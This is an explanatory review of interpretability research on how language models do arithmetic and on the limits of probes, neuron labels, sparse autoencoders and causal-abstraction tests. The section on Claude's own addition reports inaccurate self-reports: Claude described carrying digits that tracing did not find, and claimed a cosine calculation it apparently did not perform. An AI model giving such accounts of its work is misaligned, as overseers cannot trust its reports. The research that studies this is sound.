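A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide. In the smaller Llama model, they found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. When they set everything outside the circuit to its average value, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the later layers, it needed only about 200 units (1.5%) per layer.

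Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these units was active. For 226 − 68 = 158, one active unit in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. No unit singles out 158, but many raise its logit slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer. The team calls this a *bag of heuristics*, meaning an unordered collection of simple rules rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

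They sorted 91% of the important units into types of rule that they had defined in advance, then deleted units by type. Accuracy on problems to which the deleted rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Deleting the units for all the rules that applied to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than deleting equally many units for other rules, so the labels correctly predict which problems the units matter for.

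The labels predict mistakes less well. The problems the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, whereas they should have had fewer if the model failed because it lacked suitable rules. The units did push less strongly towards the right answer on the problems it got wrong, but only slightly. The matching was also loose, since a unit counted as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule picked out. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule from patterns that people recognise, and that this imposes human abstractions on the model.

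Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts arises because they describe the same units at different levels of detail. One account describes a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 as following a rule, while the other describes it as following a wave of period 10 that peaks at 5. A unit that responds to a range of results could be following a wave with a longer period, or the linear part of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important units, about 1% of the total, as sums of such waves and lines. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted ones, the units kept roughly three quarters of their performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features contribute, but only as part of a more complex mechanism. Their account also covers multiplication and division, where the helix account works less well.

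The helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on how the units work together. In the helix account, the model first forms the sum as an intermediate quantity and then reads the answer from it. In a bag of heuristics, units can push towards the answer independently, without the model first forming the sum, although some heuristics do prepare information for later layers, so they aren't entirely unordered. One way to decide between the accounts is to study a task in which the sum is needed but is not the answer, such as counting months.

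### What Claude reports about its own addition

Anthropic used a different tool to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the sum's rough size and its last digit. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes this tool as a replacement model, a copy of the original in which a more interpretable component replaces the MLP blocks after being trained to imitate them. Researchers can then graph which features contribute to which others on a particular prompt.

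In the graph for 36 + 59, one path leads from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. A second path leads from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to a feature for sums ending in 5. The second path works like a small lookup table for single digits, and it is also active in text that contains no written sums. In one reference list, Claude had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the final digits are again 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

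These paths resemble parts of both earlier accounts. Last digits correspond to short periods, rough size corresponds to long ones, and each feature looks like one of the heuristics. This is only suggestive, because the tracing study used a different model and divided it into parts differently.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the sum in that conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of this procedure. According to Anthropic, Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic.

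The process that produces a model's description of its method may therefore have no connection with the process that produced its answer. People mostly explain addition by describing carrying, so Claude would probably have given the same description if it had looked the answer up in a table. Asking a model how it works is an especially poor way to discover an unfamiliar mechanism, because the model is likely to describe a method that people already know.

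Claude's reports of its own calculations sometimes match what tracing finds. When Claude worked through a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the tracing found features for the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, in agreement with what Claude had written. Claude wrote those steps before the answer, so they could have helped produce it, whereas it explained 36 + 59 only after answering. Writing the steps first doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, though. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the tracing found no evidence of it. Tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it can't rule out that Claude also carried a digit when adding 36 and 59. The evidence against Claude's description is that the tracing found two paths that lead to 95 without a carry.

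### Six months after August

Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, and the days of the week in another. This suggested that a model could find the month six months after August by starting at August and moving halfway round the circle to February, much as the small networks were thought to add on a clock face.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found a different procedure, which they describe in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. They studied months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums. In the first three tasks, the number of months, days or hours to count forward ran up to twice the length of the cycle.

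The model's errors were an early clue. If August counts as 8, some questions give a total above 12, which has to wrap round to January. Wrapping would be no harder if the model added on a circle, but Llama-3.1-8B answered all the month questions correctly when the total was 12 or less, 68% of them when it was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was higher. Accuracy declined in the same way for hours and weekdays. Larger offsets might be harder for other reasons, so Feucht and colleagues then examined the activations.

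They used *distributed alignment search*, a form of interchange intervention in which a training procedure finds the subspace to swap. The network's own weights stay fixed. If h is an activation vector from the original prompt, h′ the corresponding vector from another prompt, and R a matrix whose columns span the subspace, the swap replaces h with

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh).

The swap changes only the part of h that lies in the subspace. The procedure adjusts R until the swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Because R is trained, a high score needs careful interpretation, which a later section discusses.

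Feucht and colleagues looked for the starting month, the offset and the answer at the last position. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should produce December. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, such swaps worked on 93.4% of test pairs for the starting month and 97.5% for the offset. Just after the block, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer worked 85.2% of the time. Weekdays and hours followed the same pattern, with the best scores between 94% and 99%. In plain sums, swapping the answer after layer 18 also worked (96.6%), but swapping either of the two numbers separately worked only 62% to 64% of the time, perhaps because the model had already begun to mix them.

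This locates the main step at layer 18 in all four tasks but doesn't show how the model performs it, because moving round a circle would also turn a starting month and an offset into an answer.

At the position of the word "August", probes could recover a circle of months across successive layers. At the last position, where the model combines its inputs, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer could already be swapped after layer 18. This negative result is weak evidence on its own because the probes searched only the five directions along which the activations varied most, and could have missed a circle in others.

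### Moving totals between tasks

Much stronger evidence came from swaps between tasks. Feucht and colleagues took the layer 18 activations from a month question and inserted the relevant part into a plain addition problem. When the month question was "six months after August", Llama-3.1-8B tended to output 14, the sum of six and August's number, eight. If the model had found the answer by moving around a circle of months, the inserted activations would have carried only February.

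The model also kept totals separate when they lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 stand for March and would share a point on a twelve-month circle, but they produced different numbers after the swap. The swap never raised the probability of a month's name. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the correct total in 63% of cases, so the model can often add correctly and then fail to convert the total to a month.

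Swaps in the other direction also worked. Inserting activations from 6 + 8 into a month question should produce February, whatever the original question was. At layer 18, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and for months about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. The training procedure found each task's subspace separately, without using swaps between tasks, so these results are not simply a product of training on such swaps.

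Swaps from months into sums produced the predicted total in just over 60% of cases, even counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. These answers may occur because month questions never need a hundreds digit, so the model leaves it unspecified.

For weekdays, the totals were 4 higher than expected if Monday is 1, so Feucht and colleagues treated Monday as 5 in these tests. They chose this shift after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. In a later test, treating Saturday as 0 worked best. The two conventions may be compatible, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, and features with periods 2, 5 and 10 cannot distinguish 10 from 0. Still, the evidence for an intermediate total is clearest for months and hours.

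### Steering, and 28 shared units

To find out how the model represents the total, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums alone to predict sines and cosines of the total. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These suit decimal numbers, and none is a natural period for months, weekdays or hours. On the three shortest periods, the total 14 has the same position as 4 and 24, which would mean April and December rather than February. The longer periods together distinguish the three totals.

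The team then used the directions these probes found in plain sums to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. March is month 3, so the total for "four months after March" is 7, which is July. Moving each Fourier feature to the angle for 6 should change the answer to June. Averaged over many prompts, the model's probabilities did shift to the intended months.

But Feucht and colleagues had to make the features ten times larger than in ordinary runs. Activations that large are far outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is stronger evidence that these directions can control the answer than that they normally do. Results also varied by prompt. Steering mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked for most targets with "seven months after January". They conclude that these features alone do not fully override what the rest of the model computes.

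To find the parts that do the adding, they looked for units in layer 18's MLP block whose outputs fall largely within the subspace for the answer to plain sums. There were 28, or 0.2% of the block. With the same threshold, 16 units qualified for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these, an hours unit, were among the 28. Two deletion experiments tested their importance:

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Only the 28 units kept in the block | The 28 units deleted | Guessing |
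|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums, numbers 1–100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The units account for most of this block's contribution, but the model still does much better than guessing without them, so other parts of the model must also help. The set is probably incomplete. The researchers picked the threshold by eye. When they kept only the 28 units, most of the new errors in plain sums involved large numbers, which suggests that they had missed units with long periods.

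The 28 units fall into groups by period, and each group writes its output along Fourier features of the same period. When the model computes four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-5 units add up to a vector pointing to 22 on the period-5 circle. The other groups do the same on their own circles. One pair of units tracks whether the total is odd or even, and deleting just these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

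This partly reconciles the helix with the bag of heuristics. A single unit that is active when one number is even and the other is odd looks like a heuristic, but the group's combined output is a position on a circle. The model passes the sum to later layers instead of going straight to an answer, so at least in Llama-3.1-8B, the sum is an intermediate quantity that the model can use for different purposes.

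It is still unclear whether the units add angles as the Clock does. Unlike in the small networks, each unit in Llama's MLP blocks computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. The trigonometric identities for adding angles require this kind of product. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 units drew mainly on the starting hour for one factor and on the offset for the other, which is consistent with adding angles. In plain sums, however, all 28 units mixed the two numbers in both factors. Feucht and colleagues also did not trace how the model converts 14 to February, a step where it makes many of its mistakes.

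### Newer models

Feucht and colleagues limit their claims to Llama-3.1-8B, and a later comparison suggests that the Fourier part of their account may not apply unchanged to other models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control answers to sums in Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images, and ranked them by how closely they matched Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 best-matching directions recovered about 84% of the full effect on the answer. In Gemma, the 11 best recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%, and only swapping both sets together produced the full effect. Steering with Fourier features produced the intended number 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% in Gemma, close to chance.

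Yet a circle with period 10 is visible in Gemma's activations from about layer 35. As with the circle of months in Llama, a clear geometric pattern was a poor guide to what controls the answer. The comparison does not show why the models differ. One possible reason is that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama writes any number below 1,000 as a single token.

There is better evidence for the idea that a model forms a whole number before it starts to write. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions in Gemma into 9 that affect the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. They then combined the 9 from a run whose answer was, say, 52 with the 13 from a run whose answer was 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but in 77.6% of such cases it wrote 7 next. It had therefore stored the second digit before writing the first. Ministral-3-14B, a model from another developer,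 showed the same division between directions. These experiments concern a late stage, layer 43 of 48 in Gemma, so they show what the model holds after adding but reveal little about how it adds.

On longer sums, something like carrying reappears. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left. For each digit, it needs the total of that column and the carry from the columns to its right. According to Wen and colleagues, it estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6.

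If this account is right, small errors in the estimate should matter most when the potential is close to a whole number, because they can push the estimate across that boundary and make the digit wrong by one. The model's errors followed that pattern. The evidence from inside the model is less direct, because it comes mainly from probes and two-dimensional maps of the final layer, which do not test whether the model computes its answer by rounding.

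Wen and colleagues can use probes to read the carry from the model's activations, as one would expect if the model used the school method. If their explanation is right, an investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model carries digits, and would miss the continuous quantity that explains its mistakes.

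## Probes and feature labels that miss or misname the mechanism

Concept matching can mislead when researchers only record a network's activations without changing them, as the carry in Qwen3-4B shows. It can go wrong in at least three ways. In a *miss*, the search fails because the network represents an equivalent of the concept in a different form. In a *misnaming*, a label fits the inputs that activate a unit most strongly but not the rest of what the unit does. In an *idle match*, the quantity is present in the activations, but the network does not use it for the behaviour in question.

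### A miss: black and white in Othello

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as C5, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was still illegal only 0.01% of the time.

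Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with an extra layer and a ReLU were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

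A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They trained linear probes to distinguish the current player's discs ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while their linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

Two squares near the centre show how the descriptions differ. Othello starts with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. Suppose Black opens at C5, which traps D5 against E5, and White replies at C6, which traps D5 along the diagonal against E4:

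| Position | Whose turn | Colour of D5 | D5 for that player | Colour of E5 | E5 for that player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | black | mine |
| After Black plays C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| After White plays C6 | Black | white | yours | black | mine |

D5 changes colour twice but is "yours" throughout, while E5 stays black and switches between "mine" and "yours". Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit gives both a weight of zero, so a linear probe can't tell black from white better than chance, even if the network stores m and t perfectly. Always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, so a probe that identified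 every empty square and was right on half of the others would score about 76%. The best linear probes for colour scored 79.6% in the first study and 75.0% in the second.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed their description by intervening on the network. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02.

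The intervention alone would not have revealed the miss, because Li and colleagues had already edited the board with their nonlinear probe, using a more elaborate method that left only 0.12 errors. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes was a better clue, since it suggested that the information was there in another form. However, a flexible probe can give a false positive by computing a quantity that the network never computed.

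Researchers guard against this with a *control task*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. They give inputs arbitrary labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. Li and colleagues used a related control, an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. On that copy the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, hardly better than the linear ones, so they were not working out the board on their own. Neither control shows what form the network uses, and for Othello-GPT somebody had to think of trying the labels "mine" and "yours" to find it.

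In a later study of the same network, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a new probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, after the researchers removed the directions that the first probe had used. That makes a second linear copy of the board unlikely at the layer they tested. But the successful probes treat each square separately. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), also about this network, describes a representation that combines the distinct concepts of square and colour. Separate probes can classify every square correctly without revealing this shared structure.

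The board representation also doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board before the legal moves. From about move 30, however, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few empty squares are left by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably has more than one way to find legal moves.

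### Misnaming: one neuron, several meanings

A common way to label a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer had a different theme in each collection of text. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone using only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

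Other neurons had the same problem. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or direction, or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions in activation space, so a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

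Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the same dataset or on similar topics lie close together. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, and a different dataset supplies different neighbours. Testing a label on several datasets catches this error only if one of them contains inputs on which the label fails.

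Two years later, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring labels on new sentences, treating each label as a prediction of when its neuron would be active. On average, 64% of the inputs that fit a label activated its neuron (*precision*), and 50% of the inputs that activated a neuron fit its label (*recall*). One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

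These labels had scored at least 0.8 in the original evaluation, which tested whether GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its label. That test used only ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The label has a precision of only 0.5, but it would usually get a perfect score because the ten excerpts are unlikely to mention 2001.

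Precision and recall catch opposite mistakes, as a small example from Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, shows. A neuron that detects pets sees pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and responds to the first three:

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 |

Showing people only the examples that activate a feature most strongly and asking whether a label fits them measures recall, so a label that is too broad, such as "animal", passes. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 ways of scoring labels. They randomly added concept labels to examples in one test and removed them in the other, then checked whether the score fell. Only five methods passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Scores based on a mix of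 top and random examples failed.

Near misses make a label's precision easier to test. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes a method for vision networks that pairs each strongly activating image with a similar image that activates the neuron only weakly, which helps rule out features the two images share. But even a label with perfect precision and recall on a test set can fail on other inputs. Vague wording also makes labels harder to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain "related to", and two careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence about Italian food fits "pizza and related food items".

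### Features that skip some of their words

Single neurons often respond to several things, so many researchers now label the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This model is trained to approximate a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Each feature has a unit, called a *latent*, whose activation measures how strongly the feature is present. Training minimises the approximation error and penalises the use of many latents at once.

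That penalty can make a latent stay inactive on inputs that clearly fit its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, which studied whether autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B had latents for the first letter of a word. One latent was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A different latent responded to "short" and also carried the information about its first letter. They call this *feature absorption*.

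A small calculation explains why training favours it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and let x₁ and x₂ be how strongly each is present. The word "short" has x₁ = x₂ = 1, and "snake" has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With one latent for each feature, "short" activates both at strength 1, a total of 2. The autoencoder can instead use the latents

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and B = √2 · x₂,

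where A adds the "starts with S" direction and B adds a direction of length one halfway between the two. For "snake", only A is active. For "short", A is 0 and B is 1.41, which gives exactly the same sum as before. The error is still zero, but the total has fallen from 2 to 1.41 and only one latent is active. When Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data in which one feature appeared only alongside another, it learned this kind of solution. It recovered features that occurred independently without any trouble.

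Chanin and colleagues also checked that Gemma used the absorbed information. Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but deleting the latent had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" direction from it. In the sense used above, absorption lowers the precision of the label "starts with S", because some inputs that fit the label do not activate the latent it describes. They call this low recall because they score the latent as a detector of the concept. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

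Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a related kind of merging becomes worthwhile, in which one latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Let λ be the penalty for each active latent, k the number of specific concepts present, and α the size of what distinguishes each from the family. Separate latents cost kλ. A single family latent costs λ plus an error of α² for each specific concept. It is therefore cheaper when

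λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For k = 3 and α = 1, the boundary is at λ = 1.5. In 30 tests on artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value.

Measuring absorption requires knowing the concept in advance. Chanin and colleagues trained probes for first letters, then looked for words that a probe classified correctly but the latent missed. Their measure stopped working after layer 17 because attention had moved the information to another position. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a later version of the measure avoids deletions and gives more consistent results across layers, but it still starts from a probe. Concept matching can therefore reveal gaps in a learned list, but only for concepts someone thought to check.

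Published feature labels can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, so sentences written to fit the label did not activate it.

The tests meant to catch wrong labels have problems too. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, stores results of a test in which a language model reads a label and judges whether marked words in an excerpt fit it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 of these test runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the positive excerpts were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and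 if the marks on negative excerpts are placed at random, the rule's score falls to 0.880, still above the models' 0.838.

There is little sign that the language models exploited this shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few excerpts where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a score that a rule can beat without reading the label is poor evidence that the label is right. On excerpts cut from ordinary text at random points, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations with the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The labels contain information about the features, but much less than the stored scores suggest.

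### Idle matches

A probe can read information that a network does not use, as the untrained copy of Othello-GPT shows. Its moves were illegal 93% of the time, yet linear probes recovered the state of about 73% of squares, well above the 53% that comes from always answering "empty". Random weights preserve some information about earlier moves, and a probe can read it. The result depends on the set-up, and Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for their own untrained network. A trained network can also contain information it does not use, and the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B appears to be an example.

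Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons that GPT-4 had labelled affect the model's output as their labels suggest. They used tasks that depend on the labelled concept, such as naming a country's capital or changing the tense of a verb, and ran interchange interventions on the neurons with the most relevant labels, replacing their activations with those from another input. On most tasks, these swaps changed the answer as predicted about as often as swaps of randomly chosen neurons. Swaps of neurons labelled for numbers did somewhat better than random ones. Swaps of neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept did far better still, so the layers contained information that the model used, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons carried it.

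The labelled neurons may still have contributed to the network's answers despite these results. Their labels were often wrong, which could explain some of the failures, and a single neuron may be too small a unit to test. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping just one neuron changed the answer as predicted. When an intervention has no effect on the tasks researchers try, the network may still use the quantity on other tasks, or another component may have compensated.

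### Concepts without human names

An investigator whose list of concepts is too short can draw candidates from the network itself. Chess is well suited to this because DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing only against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later searched for concepts that people do not have, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

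When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search. They looked for a direction along which the activations stayed higher throughout the preferred continuation, or lower if the plan was to avoid something, and favoured directions that used few units. They could find a direction without saying what it meant. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts the program had learned late in training.

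The team filtered the list for teachability and then for novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns in human games could, and removed 27.1% of those left.

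Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts from examples. Each tried puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

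This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn concepts from a network without first naming them. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The study helped to rule out general improvement in the earlier AlphaZero by comparing its progress with the progress it made when trained on random positions, but it made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

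The method can find concepts that are absent from the human list, but it can still miss concepts that do not correspond to a direction, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The filters and lessons also do not show whether AlphaZero uses the directions to choose its moves, since a direction could be higher in good lines of play without affecting the choice. The researchers taught the concepts by example and warned that their own descriptions might oversimplify them. One description refers to manoeuvring pieces across the board, which could fit many plans.

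Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for a model's concepts. Calling a unit a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume it matches the human concept of sentiment, whereas an unfamiliar name would remind them that the two may differ. To show how this could work, they taught a language model new words without changing its weights. Two of the words stood for human concepts about the length and variety of answers, and a third for the model's own concept of a good answer.

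Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that a long enough description in ordinary language could express any concept, but they reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". They disagree with a second objection, that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They expect that once models surpass people, people will lack the concepts behind the models' abilities.

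A new word may keep people from importing an old meaning, but it does not establish what the word should mean. Researchers would still have to check which inputs the word covers and whether the network uses the concept it names. Othello-GPT could have been described without new vocabulary, since "mine" and "yours" are ordinary words that the first investigators had not tried.

*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are well suited to discovering unknown concepts, and they can produce candidates that nobody would have listed. But their design still fixes in advance what form a concept can take, such as a direction or a feature that is usually absent, and the features they learn can change from one training run to the next. They can also miss concepts that people already have. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no autoencoder latent identified first letters as well as an ordinary probe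 trained to do so.

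## When a causal test confirms the wrong algorithm

A probe can read a quantity that the network does not use. Interventions are a natural way to check for this, because replacing an unused quantity should not change the output. They work best when the investigator names a few units in advance and swaps their activations between two inputs. But networks often spread a quantity across many units, so researchers commonly train an alignment map to find what to swap. They train it to make the swaps produce the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. This can sometimes succeed even when the network runs a different algorithm or has learned nothing at all.

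### Training a map to pass the test

Suppose a network receives four objects and has to answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. In symbols, the function is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). One algorithm for it checks each pair and then compares the two results. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this algorithm and others with distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues later applied to Llama. It has six steps:

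1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables, such as v, which is true if the first two objects match. Choose a layer of the network and how many coordinates v may occupy there.
2. Start with an untrained alignment map φ. This is a reversible function that turns the layer's activations h into equally many new coordinates, φ(h). Reserve some of them for v.
3. Draw two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the algorithm on the base, but give v the value it has on the source, and record the answer.
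4. Run the network on both inputs. Replace the reserved coordinates of the base with those of the source, convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust φ to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's weights fixed. Repeat with new pairs.
6. On pairs held back from training, count how often the two answers agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

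If the base is A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches and the answer is "no". If the source is D, E, F, F, its first pair doesn't match, so v is false. When this value replaces the base's v, neither pair counts as a match, so the answer should change to "yes".

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under φ if the two agree for every base and source, including when several variables change at once. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's original 2019 definition is stricter because it requires agreement for every value a variable could take, whereas researchers in practice test only values that some input produces.

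The choice of φ limits how the network can encode each variable. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable must have its own units. If φ is a rotation, the usual choice, each variable must have its own directions. If φ is a reversible neural network, a variable can take almost any form. The definition of causal abstraction permits all three.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under five conditions, every algorithm that computes a function is a causal abstraction of every network that computes the same function. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

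One condition is that the inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as texts and digital images can. Another is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. Transformers with random weights meet this condition with probability one, if rounding is ignored, and Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million they tested on their small trained network. At every layer, some setting of the activations must also lead to each possible output, whether or not any input produces that setting. This seems to hold for most language models, although some may be unable to output certain tokens. The network needs enough layers and units to give each variable its own coordinate, with at least one left over in each layer. Finally, the network must answer correctly when nobody intervenes, because otherwise it would already disagree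 with the algorithm.

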